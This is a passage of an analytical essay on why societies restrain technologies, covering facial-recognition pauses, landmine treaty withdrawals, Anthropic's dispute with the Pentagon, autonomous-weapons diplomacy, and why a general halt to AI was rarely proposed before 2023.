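| IBM | It would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition | Not significant, according to a person whom CNBC quoted | Won a £54.7 million British government contract in 2023 that included face matching |
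| Amazon | Police could not use its software for a year | One sheriff's office in Oregon had been paying about $7 a month | Extended the pause indefinitely in 2021 |
| Microsoft | It would not sell to American police until a national law was in place | None, since it said it had no such customers | Barred American police in 2024 from using its OpenAI service for facial recognition |

IBM said the British system was not general-purpose and so did not break its promise. None of the three companies published its revenue from police facial recognition, and they may have given up future sales worth much more. Still, what is known suggests they had very little to lose. Companies that depended on police customers behaved differently. Clearview AI, which said that summer that more than 2,400 American police agencies were using its software, kept selling to them.

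Giving up the business may well have hurt these companies less than keeping it. In 2018 Google was losing engineers who were hard to replace, and in 2020 any company selling facial recognition to the police risked its reputation. Amazon and Microsoft also asked Congress to regulate the technology, which would have applied the same limits to their competitors.

### When the price rose

A restraint that carries little risk at first can become dangerous later. Scharre and Lamberth describe how Japan's rulers almost stopped making guns for about 250 years from the early seventeenth century. Gunsmiths produced at most a few hundred small guns a year for a warrior class of about half a million. This was safe as long as no foreign power threatened the country. But when American warships carrying 64-pounder guns entered Tokyo Bay in 1853, they faced coastal cannons that were more than 200 years old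 and fired shot of six to eight pounds. Japan then modernised its army and navy within a few decades. Some historians think this account, from a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, exaggerates how far Japan gave up guns.

The landmine treaty is a clearer case. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that after the Cold War many countries felt they were giving up weapons they were not using anyway. Finland and Ukraine talked of leaving the treaty as early as 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia's other neighbours had to consider how they would slow an advancing army.

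In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended withdrawal, and Finland announced the same intention two weeks later. The parliaments approved withdrawal by wide margins, including 66 to 14 in Latvia, where opposition was strongest, and 413 to 15 in Poland's lower house. A withdrawal takes effect six months after a state notifies the UN, and all five countries had left by 20 February 2026.

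A country that is at war when the six months end cannot leave until the war is over. Ukraine therefore could not withdraw. In July 2025 it instead declared that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not provide for suspension.

These withdrawals fit the cost explanation well, since the countries that left were those whose need for mines had grown most. About 160 states remained, and most of them had no comparable reason to want mines. Norway is an exception, because it also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty. It had hosted the final negotiations in 1997, and its government said that leaving would weaken the stigma attached to mines. A government can evidently value a ban enough to keep it at some military disadvantage.

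In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles the list of applications it had pledged not to pursue, and promised instead to use human oversight and follow international law. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Five months later, the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each.

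Keeping the pledge would have cost Google more in 2025 than in 2018, because the Pentagon was buying much more AI and Google's rivals had already started selling to it. Breaking the pledge had also become easier, because the staff no longer had the influence that had ended Google's work on Maven. In 2024 the company had dismissed about 50 employees after protests over a contract with the Israeli government. Still, the timing does not prove that Google changed its principles to win military contracts.

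### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept two of its restrictions on their use when they became expensive. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) documents the facts unusually well. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or directly see how the Pentagon was using the model. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not these two.

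Anthropic gave different reasons for the two restrictions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. He objected to autonomous weapons because he thought current AI systems were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets on their own. He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. Anthropic was refusing this use only until the technology improved, whereas campaigners for a treaty want a permanent rule.

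The Pentagon does not seem to have been giving up anything it wanted to do at the time. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. Amodei said that, to the company's knowledge, the two exceptions had not slowed the armed forces' use of its models. Officials objected to letting a supplier decide. Common Dreams quoted a Pentagon spokesman as saying that no company would "dictate the terms" of the Pentagon's operational decisions.

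Governments may refuse a limit they have no plans to exceed, because they don't know what they will want later. They therefore give up more than it appears when they accept a restraint on an unfamiliar technology.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use a Cold War law to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The supply chain designation is meant for suppliers that might sabotage or compromise military systems. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI became public within hours.

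Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. The judge noted that Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a threat to national security. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that, in the court's view, the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions.

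The two courts were considering different measures, but their disagreement affects how much of Anthropic's loss can be attributed to its restraint. If the California judge was right, the government penalized Anthropic largely for its public criticism, and a company that refused quietly might have lost only a contract. If the Washington majority was right, the restraint itself led to large losses. Karen Henderson, the dissenting judge in Washington, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same designation.

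Anthropic's losses are hard to estimate. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, while the company reported in February 2026 that its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year. The designation put much more at risk, because military contractors might also stop using Claude. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. In April the judges described this as a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company.

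In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) had told customers that the designation affected only work done directly under Pentagon contracts. That autumn Anthropic nevertheless warned investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). It has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, since it has reversed similar rulings before.

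Anthropic's refusal shows that a company can keep a restraint even as it stands to lose more by doing so, at least when the customer it offends provides a small share of its income. But the refusal only stopped the Pentagon from using Claude for these purposes. The Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, and Hegseth had told Amodei that there were many and that none had raised such concerns.

### Did the war in Ukraine make a ban too expensive?

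When states began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, few armies had any to give up. The war in Ukraine has since made small drones central to fighting on land, and Ukraine said it built more than two million drones in 2024. Human pilots steer most of them by radio, which the enemy can jam. Both sides have therefore added software that can follow a target over the last few hundred metres after the pilot loses contact. These drones show why armies want more autonomy, though they are not autonomous weapons in the strict sense if the pilot chose the target.

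The war also made one way to enforce a ban harder to accept. Scharre and Lamberth pointed out in 2022 that autonomy is hard to see from the outside, and that a government could change a weapon's software after inspectors left. They suggested that states worried about swarms of small drones could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they used, because inspectors could at least recognise a small drone. Few governments would accept that ban now, because they would be giving up much more than before the war.

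Some governments became more cautious about even discussing limits. In a UN General Assembly committee in November 2024, Ukraine, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania abstained on a resolution that mainly called for further consultations on autonomous weapons. Four of the five left the landmine treaty soon afterwards. A year later the United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution, joined Russia in voting against a similar one, which still passed by 156 votes to 5. The change of president in Washington probably explains the American vote better than the war in Ukraine.

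Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons nevertheless seems to have grown between 2020 and 2026, though the later count uses a looser test of support. Most countries have no large programme to build such weapons, so a treaty would require them to give up little while limiting the armies they fear.

Russia and the United States had the most to lose from binding limits, and both had opposed them before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The war therefore cannot have caused their opposition, though it probably hardened Russia's. According to Løvold, the two countries weakened the report of the CCW's expert group in September 2026. At the review conference that November, a clear majority of states at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen of them wanted to finish within a year.

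On the last night the majority made repeated concessions. They offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, then dropped the presumption. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, calls the eventual plan to "elaborate" an instrument only a minimal consensus.

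### The price of talking

Russia and the United States probably kept attending the talks because they had much less to lose by discussing a ban than by accepting one. The CCW decides by consensus, and a protocol binds only the states that accept it, so joining the talks is very unlikely to leave a government facing a ban it does not want. A government therefore risks little by discussing a ban, even on a weapon it considers extremely valuable, though it still has to send diplomats and may have to refuse in public.

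The probability is slightly above zero. Other governments can take a proposal to another forum, as they did with landmines, and the resulting treaty can put pressure even on countries that never joined, such as the United States. A mandate to negotiate also leads people to expect a treaty. This may be why Russia fought so hard over the word "negotiate" even though it could still have vetoed the result.

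San Francisco's supervisors could ban facial recognition by a majority vote, and the police had no veto, so p was high. C was low because the police department had tested the technology but did not depend on it, and the city kept its other surveillance equipment. The low cost helped the supervisors adopt their ban, whereas in Geneva the veto made it safe to discuss a ban that some governments would have found very costly.

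A general halt would have required governments to give up far more than a ban on autonomous weapons would. But any government with a veto could have discussed either at almost no risk, so the size of the sacrifice alone cannot explain why a halt was not on the agenda.

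## Why was a halt to AI in general harder to propose?

Before 2023, the best-known proposal to halt AI was *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the magazine *Wired* by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the large computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) argued for relinquishment, which means choosing to give up a technology or a line of research.

### The exchange of 2000

Joy was worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter atom by atom). He thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030. An atomic bomb takes rare materials and large factories, but the new technologies would need only knowledge, and their products might copy themselves. A few people could then do as much damage as a state. Joy considered defences, such as an artificial immune system against rogue nanomachines, but concluded that they would be at least as dangerous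 as the threats themselves. He therefore proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge" as well as particular products.

Joy's model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. These weapons took enormous effort to create but were easy to copy, so developing them would have helped arm America's enemies. Joy admitted that his own proposal would be harder to check, because companies were developing the new technologies for sale and inspectors would have to see their secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle when necessary.

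Joy also looked for sponsors. He raised the subject at two events of the Aspen Institute, an American policy forum, and suggested that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take it up alongside its work with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists have discussed nuclear arms control since 1957. There is no sign that either organisation later campaigned for relinquishment.

Joy first became alarmed after talking with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with their machines. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the dangers were real but that Joy wanted to give up far too much. Kurzweil thought the issue was how broadly people should relinquish technology. He rejected giving up all of it, as the Unabomber, a terrorist whose manifesto both men quoted, wanted to do. He also rejected giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology, and accepted only "fine-grained"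 relinquishment, which rules out particular designs. His main example was a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists should not build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment.

Kurzweil gave several reasons for rejecting the broader kind. Nanotechnology resulted from a general trend towards smaller parts, which many projects were pursuing for different purposes, so there was no central effort to stop. A ban would deprive cancer patients of future treatments and drive the research underground, where terrorists might end up as the only experts. Competition also made progress necessary, and giving it up "would be economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations".

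Kurzweil agreed with the Unabomber that the good and bad parts of modern technology depend on each other. Medicine, for example, needs advances in chemistry, physics and computer science. If this dependence had no exceptions, it would rule out fine-grained relinquishment as well. Kurzweil evidently thought there were exceptions, but his examples were all from nanotechnology. He did not describe any kind of AI that engineers could give up while keeping the rest.

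In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More went further, calling relinquishment both unworkable and unethical. He argued that six billion people would never agree to it, and that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are much easier to detect. If only some people gave up a technology, they would leave themselves vulnerable to less scrupulous people who kept it. Joy's reasoning resembled Pascal's wager, in which a small sacrifice is worth making to avoid an enormous loss, but More thought the sacrifice would be large because billions of people would go on suffering from diseases that the new technologies might cure.

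Michael Dertouzos, who ran the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), doubted the forecasts of machine intelligence. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he and Kurzweil both rejected relinquishment, but for different reasons. Dertouzos argued that people had always been bad at judging where technologies were heading, so they should not give one up because of reasoning alone. He thought nobody had any basis for saying whether machine intelligence would arrive. Kurzweil answered that people don't need to foresee every use of a technology to see that it is dangerous. Dertouzos's argument is less reassuring than he seems to have intended, since someone who cannot predict a danger cannot rule it out either.

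The exchange was lively and well publicised, but the people who answered Joy were inventors, philosophers and professors, and no minister or legislature had to reply.

### What exactly would have stopped?

Joy never listed what should stop. He sometimes wrote of limiting whole technologies and sometimes of limiting "certain" ones. He hoped people would understand what to relinquish once they had agreed on the future they wanted.

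A halt to AI in general was hard to define because the term has no clear boundary. By 2022 it covered spam filters, route planners, credit scoring, software that reads medical scans and large language models, many of them built with similar methods and running on similar chips. The European Commission's draft AI Act of 2021 defined AI by a list of techniques so broad that it included statistical estimation. The member states removed the statistical methods in their position of December 2022. The Commission could manage with an imperfect definition because its prohibitions applied to specific practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. In a general halt, the definition alone would determine what had to stop, so a poor one could stop ordinary software or miss the systems that people feared.

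A government could instead have limited the amount of computing used to train a system. OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known language model of 2020, took roughly 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and a rule could have prohibited training runs that used more. But any fixed limit would become looser with time, because engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computing. OpenAI estimated in 2020 that the computing needed to train an image classifier to a given standard had halved every 16 months since 2012. At that rate, after four years a fixed limit would allow systems that had once needed eight times as much computing. The rate may be different for language models.

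A temporary halt would also have needed a rule for when it would end. Its supporters would presumably have wanted evidence that more capable systems were safe, but in 2022 no accepted test could have provided it.

Autonomous weapons were also hard to define, and diplomats kept discussing them through years of argument over the definition. But the diplomats agreed that the subject was weapons. Anyone proposing a halt to AI would first have had to explain to ministers which of their ministries' own computer systems it would cover.

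### Could anyone have checked?

A government that halted its AI research would want to know that its rivals had done the same. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe examine why states can check on each other for some technologies but not others. Nearly every technology has both military and civilian uses, so they classify technologies in two ways.

*Distinguishability* is how easily a technology's military uses can be told from its civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the military and civilian versions are developed and deployed differently, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. When the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to look more closely.

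*Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. When integration is high, an inspector who comes to check one thing will see many others. States accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear plants partly because those inspections reveal little about the rest of a country's forces.

The worst combination is low distinguishability and high integration, because states need close inspections but cannot safely allow them. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". They studied 24 military technologies, some in more than one period, and placed five cases in this zone: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biological weapons since 1953. Of these, only biological weapons came under a treaty, and it has no verification system. Joy held up this treaty as an example of relinquishment, but the Soviet Union signed it in 1972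 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

The talks on anti-satellite weapons show how the problem arises. In 1978 the Carter administration wanted a ban it could verify. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans refused because they regarded the shuttle as civilian, but they struggled to find a way to prove that it was. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might reveal so much that they would create "an unacceptable risk".

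The table applies the two measures to the relevant technologies. Vaynman and Volpe classified lasers but not landmines or autonomous weapons, so for those the table uses their nearest categories, conventional explosives and recent drones. The entry for AI comes from predictions in their conclusion.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian uses? | How widely is it used? | What came of attempts to limit it? |
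|---|---|---|---|
| Lasers | Yes | Widely | Agreements that states check with their own intelligence |
| Landmines (as explosives) | Yes | Widely | Agreements that states check with their own intelligence |
| Autonomous weapons (as drones) | No | Widely | States considered limits but agreed on none |
| AI in general | Probably not | Widely, and increasingly so | Vaynman and Volpe expect "insurmountable challenges" |

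The category of explosives probably understates how easy it is to recognise landmines, which have almost no civilian use.

The prediction about AI is less well supported than the rest. Vaynman and Volpe excluded from their data any technology that is only a component of weapons or only improves them, such as microprocessors and electricity. AI is arguably more like these than like a drone. Vaynman and Volpe note that no treaty limits the excluded technologies, but also that states would have gained little from limiting them.

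Their argument is also about agreements that forbid military uses and allow civilian ones. A halt that covered both would make part of an inspector's job easier, because inspectors would not need to determine what a large training run was for. Joy had similarly written that checking is harder the more forbidden work resembles permitted work. Inspectors would still have to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as weather forecasting. They would also have to enter data centres that hold the secrets of thousands of companies, so integration would be at least as great a problem as for a ban on military AI.

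The dead zone does not explain the silence about a general halt to AI, because governments have discussed limits on weapons even where poor prospects for verification prevented an agreement. The superpowers held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, and states have considered limits on cyber weapons and drones.

### What AI was worth by 2022

When Kurzweil wrote of economic suicide in 2000, he was mostly talking about future gains. By 2022, investors were already putting large sums into AI. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, put private investment in AI that year at $91.9 billion, about a quarter less than in 2021 but 18 times as much as in 2013. American companies received $47.4 billion of it and Chinese companies $13.4 billion. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, half of the responding companies used AI in at least one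 part of their business, up from a fifth in 2017.

Governments had made plans that depended on this growth. Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017, and by the end of 2022 the AI Index had counted 62 of them. China's strategy, also from 2017, aimed for a core AI industry worth a trillion yuan, or about $150 billion, by 2030. The consultancy PwC predicted AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030. Consultancies have a reason to be optimistic because they sell advice on AI, but officials often quoted such figures.

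A narrow ban could fit into governments' plans to develop AI. In 2020 the European Commission said it wanted to attract more than €20 billion a year of AI investment to the EU, and a year later it proposed banning a few practices, partly so that people would trust other uses of AI. A general halt would have contradicted published policy in dozens of countries, and an official who supported one would have been arguing against their own government's strategy.

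The economist Mancur Olson described a further difficulty in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a policy would impose large losses on a few organisations and benefit many people, usually only the few organise. Each person in the larger group will benefit whether or not they help, so most leave the work to others. A halt to AI would likewise have imposed losses on a small number of technology companies, their investors and their researchers, who all knew they stood to lose. The benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe, would have gone to everybody, including people not yet born.

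Someone who believed in a 5 per cent chance of extinction had a very large personal stake, but no reason to think that their own effort would make a difference. The common summary of Olson's argument, that the benefits are too thinly spread for anyone to care, would therefore be wrong here.

However, Olson's theory predicts less campaigning than actually happens. Most of the people who worked on the landmine campaign, for example, would never have stepped on a mine. Paid staff and charitable foundations can campaign when scattered beneficiaries will not. The companies also did not need to defeat a proposal to halt AI before 2023, because no such proposal was on any agenda. At most, potential sponsors may have foreseen the companies' opposition and chosen an easier goal.

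### Was the danger too speculative?

In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. His comparison became the standard way of dismissing the subject. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

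Surveys from before 2023 suggest that Ng's confidence was not typical of researchers, though few of them thought the danger was close. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI specialists in 2012 and 2013. Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016 and again in 2022, and Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed specialists in language processing in 2022. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed the American public, and the polling company Ipsos asked about autonomous weapons for the campaign against them.

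| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 AI specialists | The long-run effect of human-level AI | An average 18 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 machine-learning researchers | The long-run effect of AI that outperforms people at every task | A median 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction |
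| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 327 language-processing researchers | Whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36 per cent agreed |
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | 2,000 American adults | Whether to develop AI that could do most paid work better than people | 31 per cent in favour, 27 per cent against |
| Ipsos, 2018 | About 18,800 adults in 26 countries | The use of lethal autonomous weapons in war | 22 per cent in favour, 61 per cent against |

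Response rates were low, at about 31 per cent for Müller and Bostrom's survey and 21 per cent for the 2016 survey, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Even so, a substantial minority of researchers took the possibility of a catastrophe seriously. Researchers also thought there was plenty of time. The combined forecast in 2016 gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at every task within 45 years. Researchers mostly wanted more work on safety, and in 2022, 69 per cent said society should give it higher priority, up from 49 per cent in 2016. None of these surveys asked whether AI research should stop, which suggests that their designers did not regard a halt as a serious option.

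The American public was almost evenly divided about developing very advanced AI. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 34 per cent expected it to be harmful on balance, including 12 per cent who thought the result could be extremely bad, possibly human extinction. Over a quarter opposed building it. A politician who proposed a halt would have started with some support, so public opinion does not explain why nobody proposed one.

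Opposition to autonomous weapons was much stronger, but the wording of the question may have encouraged it. Ipsos told people that the United Nations was reviewing the legal and moral implications of these weapons before asking what they thought. In experiments that the political scientist Michael Horowitz published in 2016, Americans became more willing to support autonomous weapons when they read that other countries were developing them. People probably didn't hold firm views on either subject.

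Blinding lasers eventually reached the agenda despite an early reputation as science fiction, and autonomous weapons did so despite comparisons to the Terminator. In both cases campaigners could point to something an army had bought or was developing. Before 2023 the most capable AI systems wrote passable essays and played board games extremely well. Someone who wanted to halt AI had to argue from a trend to a machine that did not exist, and many people shared Dertouzos's doubts about such arguments.

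### What if a rival carried on?

Joy's critics often said that other people would continue the research. McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, made this case against regulating AI at length in *Accelerating AI*. He argued that countries could gain a military advantage from AI and would therefore not give it up, and that any attempt to restrict research would end up "empowering the worst nations on earth". He also argued that even within one country, a government would find it very hard to stop individuals. He wanted the United States to pay for research into AI that would not harm people, so that this kind of AI would be developed first.

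Politicians soon talked about AI in the same way. China's 2017 strategy aimed to make it the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That September, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In 2021, an American commission on AI and national security recommended raising civilian research spending on AI to $32 billion a year and opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons.

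The argument about individuals has become less convincing. Joy, Kurzweil and McGinnis all expected dangerous research to need little more than knowledge and ordinary equipment. But by 2020 the most capable language models needed thousands of specialised chips and cost millions of dollars to train, so halting the largest systems would mostly have meant stopping a few companies and governments.

Rivalry between states is a more serious obstacle, but its strength depends on what governments believe about the danger. A state that carries on after its rival has stopped gains V if its AI works as intended and loses L if the AI causes a catastrophe, which happens with probability p. Carrying on has a positive expected value only if (1 − p)V is greater than pL. If p is 5 per cent, V must be more than a nineteenth of L. A government that took this risk seriously and included the destruction of its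 own country in L might well prefer to stop, as long as it could be sure that its rival had too. A government that put p close to zero would carry on whatever its rival did.

No government used such a formula to make decisions about AI, and the surveys were not about a single state's project. The calculation still shows how rivalry and disbelief in the danger together made a halt harder to propose. Before 2023, most officials seem to have seen AI as a source of power and barely considered that it might harm the country that built it, so a halt looked like a mere concession to rivals.

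Rivalry does not always stop a state from giving up a weapon it believes is dangerous. In Joy's favourite example, the United States gave up biological weapons during the Cold War, without waiting for the Soviet Union, because it concluded that developing them would make the country less safe. Governments have also held most of their talks on limiting weapons with rivals. Rivalry gives states a reason to refuse a proposal or insist on verification, but it also makes them want limits on each other.

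### Research that people did give up

Despite these obstacles, people can stop valuable or wide-ranging research before it has visibly hurt anyone. Biologists did so in 1974, when they had just learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. That July, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues, writing for a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. These would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, or inserted DNA from viruses that might cause cancer. Nobody had fallen ill, and Berg's group admitted that they were guessing about the risk.

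As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few would remain off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in 1976. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made Harvard and MIT suspend some of the experiments while a committee of residents examined the danger. Restraint had an established sponsor and a place on the official agenda, so it was politically thinkable even though the research had no victims.

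The episode is good evidence that people will discuss a ban before anyone has been harmed, but weaker evidence that governments could have halted AI. The biologists postponed a short list of experiments for seven months while other genetic research continued, which is close to what Kurzweil meant by fine-grained relinquishment. Few laboratories could use the technique, and the NIH could withhold money from those that broke the rules. No industry existed to object, because Genentech, the first company built on recombinant DNA, was founded only in 1976. AI research in 2022 was spread across universities and companies that published more than 240,000 papers, and no single funder could have stopped it.

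Human reproductive cloning is another case. In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within days, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private laboratories to hold off too. The Extropy Institute essay criticized leaders for doing this without thinking. Dozens of countries later prohibited the practice, and nobody is known to have cloned a person.

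Human cloning had only hypothetical victims, but they were easy to describe. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 cloning attempts, and doctors could predict that most cloned human embryos would die and that some babies would be born with serious defects. The prohibited act, placing a cloned embryo in a womb, was also clear, and very few people would have paid for it.

In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations for a treaty against reproductive cloning, a practice almost every government opposed. The United States and others insisted on prohibiting all human cloning, including the cloning of embryos for medical research. Countries that wanted the research refused, and in 2005 the General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34. Governments were willing to discuss the wider ban for years, but its breadth probably prevented a treaty.

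### Maas's list

Some researchers have collected such cases to learn whether AI could be restrained. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on Verfassungsblog, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate how often countries have given up promising technologies, because they remember the weapons that were built and forget those that were only planned. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. Maas has said that his full survey contains about 160 candidate cases, many of which need further investigation.

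The number is less impressive than it sounds, because people abandon technologies for many reasons. The essay attributes the electric car's decline after the 1900s to drivers who found petrol engines more masculine. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on the essay in an online forum, thought the limits of early batteries were a far more plausible reason, since the energy batteries could store for their weight increased about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. The two explanations overlap somewhat, because the electric car's image came partly from its use for short journeys, but a technology that loses to a better one has not been restrained in any useful sense.

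Several other cases have the same weakness. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. Another case is the ten-year AI programme in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to develop "machines that think". DARPA cancelled it in the early 1990s, after it disappointed its backers, and moved the money to more practical computing, so fear of intelligent machines had little to do with the decision.

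The Verfassungsblog essay recognises this problem. It says that decision-makers sometimes thought, rightly or wrongly, that a technology would not work or would cost too much, and that in other cases the main cause of restraint was political instability, infighting within institutions or diplomatic haggling. Restraint seems to have come from real concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only "a few cases". Even these few cases refute the claim that countries always build whatever gives them an advantage.

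Geoengineering may be one of the best examples. It would cool the planet by methods such as spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list from a research group that Grace helped to found, estimates its value at one to ten trillion dollars a year by the middle of the century. Yet no large country has deployed it, and in 2021 Harvard researchers called off a balloon flight in Sweden that would only have tested equipment, after indigenous and environmental groups objected. Olson's logic favoured restraint here because geoengineering is valuable to the world as a whole, but no company was making much money from it and nobody else had a large private interest in going ahead.

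The Verfassungsblog essay names three features that seem to have made restraint easier in the past: a long development period with nothing to sell, a single institution in control, and public dislike of the technology. A nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, is useless until it flies, and the government paying for it can cancel it at any point. AI companies, by contrast, could sell translation, advertising and image search while they worked towards something more general, and if one stopped, its competitors could take its customers.

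The biologists of 1974 also had a reason to act that AI researchers lacked, because they were about to do the experiments themselves and could name the ones that frightened them. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers to Asilomar in deliberate imitation of the biologists' meeting. The researchers drew up 23 principles, which included one against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons but no call to stop building more capable AI.

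## Who was willing to campaign for each kind of ban?

Autonomous weapons had no confirmed victims and no close precedent, and powerful armies wanted them, yet diplomats discussed a ban for years. Some political scientists think the features of a cause matter less than which organisations take it up. If they are right, a general halt to AI may have stayed off the agenda mainly because nobody with influence asked for one.

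### Carpenter's four weapons

In the 2000s the political scientist Clifford Bob argued that a few large human rights organisations hold most of the staff, money, credibility and access to governments, so a small group with a grievance usually needs one of them as a sponsor. Charli Carpenter of the University of Massachusetts Amherst applied this idea to weapons in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011). She asked why campaigners had won bans on some weapons while ignoring at least as many similar ones, and concluded that Human Rights Watch and the ICRC had chosen some weapons and not others, and that smaller groups had followed their lead.

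Carpenter compared two weapons that states had banned with two that campaigners were neglecting when she wrote. The table adds what was known about the harm each weapon had done.

| Weapon | Known harm by 2011 | Support from the two gatekeepers | Result by 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Very large numbers of civilians killed or maimed | Human Rights Watch from 1992, ICRC from 1994 | Treaty in 1997 |
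| Blinding lasers | Almost none | Both | Protocol in 1995 |
| Depleted uranium | Disputed | Neither sought a ban | UN resolutions, but no negotiations |
| Autonomous weapons | None | Neither | None |

Support from the gatekeepers matches the results better than known harm does, most clearly for blinding lasers.

Depleted uranium, the metal left over from enriching uranium for reactors or bombs, is about 1.7 times as dense as lead, so armies use it in shells that pierce tank armour. American forces fired roughly 300 tonnes of it in the 1991 Gulf War. The shells burn on impact and leave a toxic, weakly radioactive dust, which some veterans and Iraqi doctors blamed for cancers and birth defects. International studies mostly found little risk away from heavily contaminated places. The gatekeepers may therefore have stayed out because the evidence of harm was weak. If so, a feature of the weapon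 explains both why they neglected it and why no treaty bans it.

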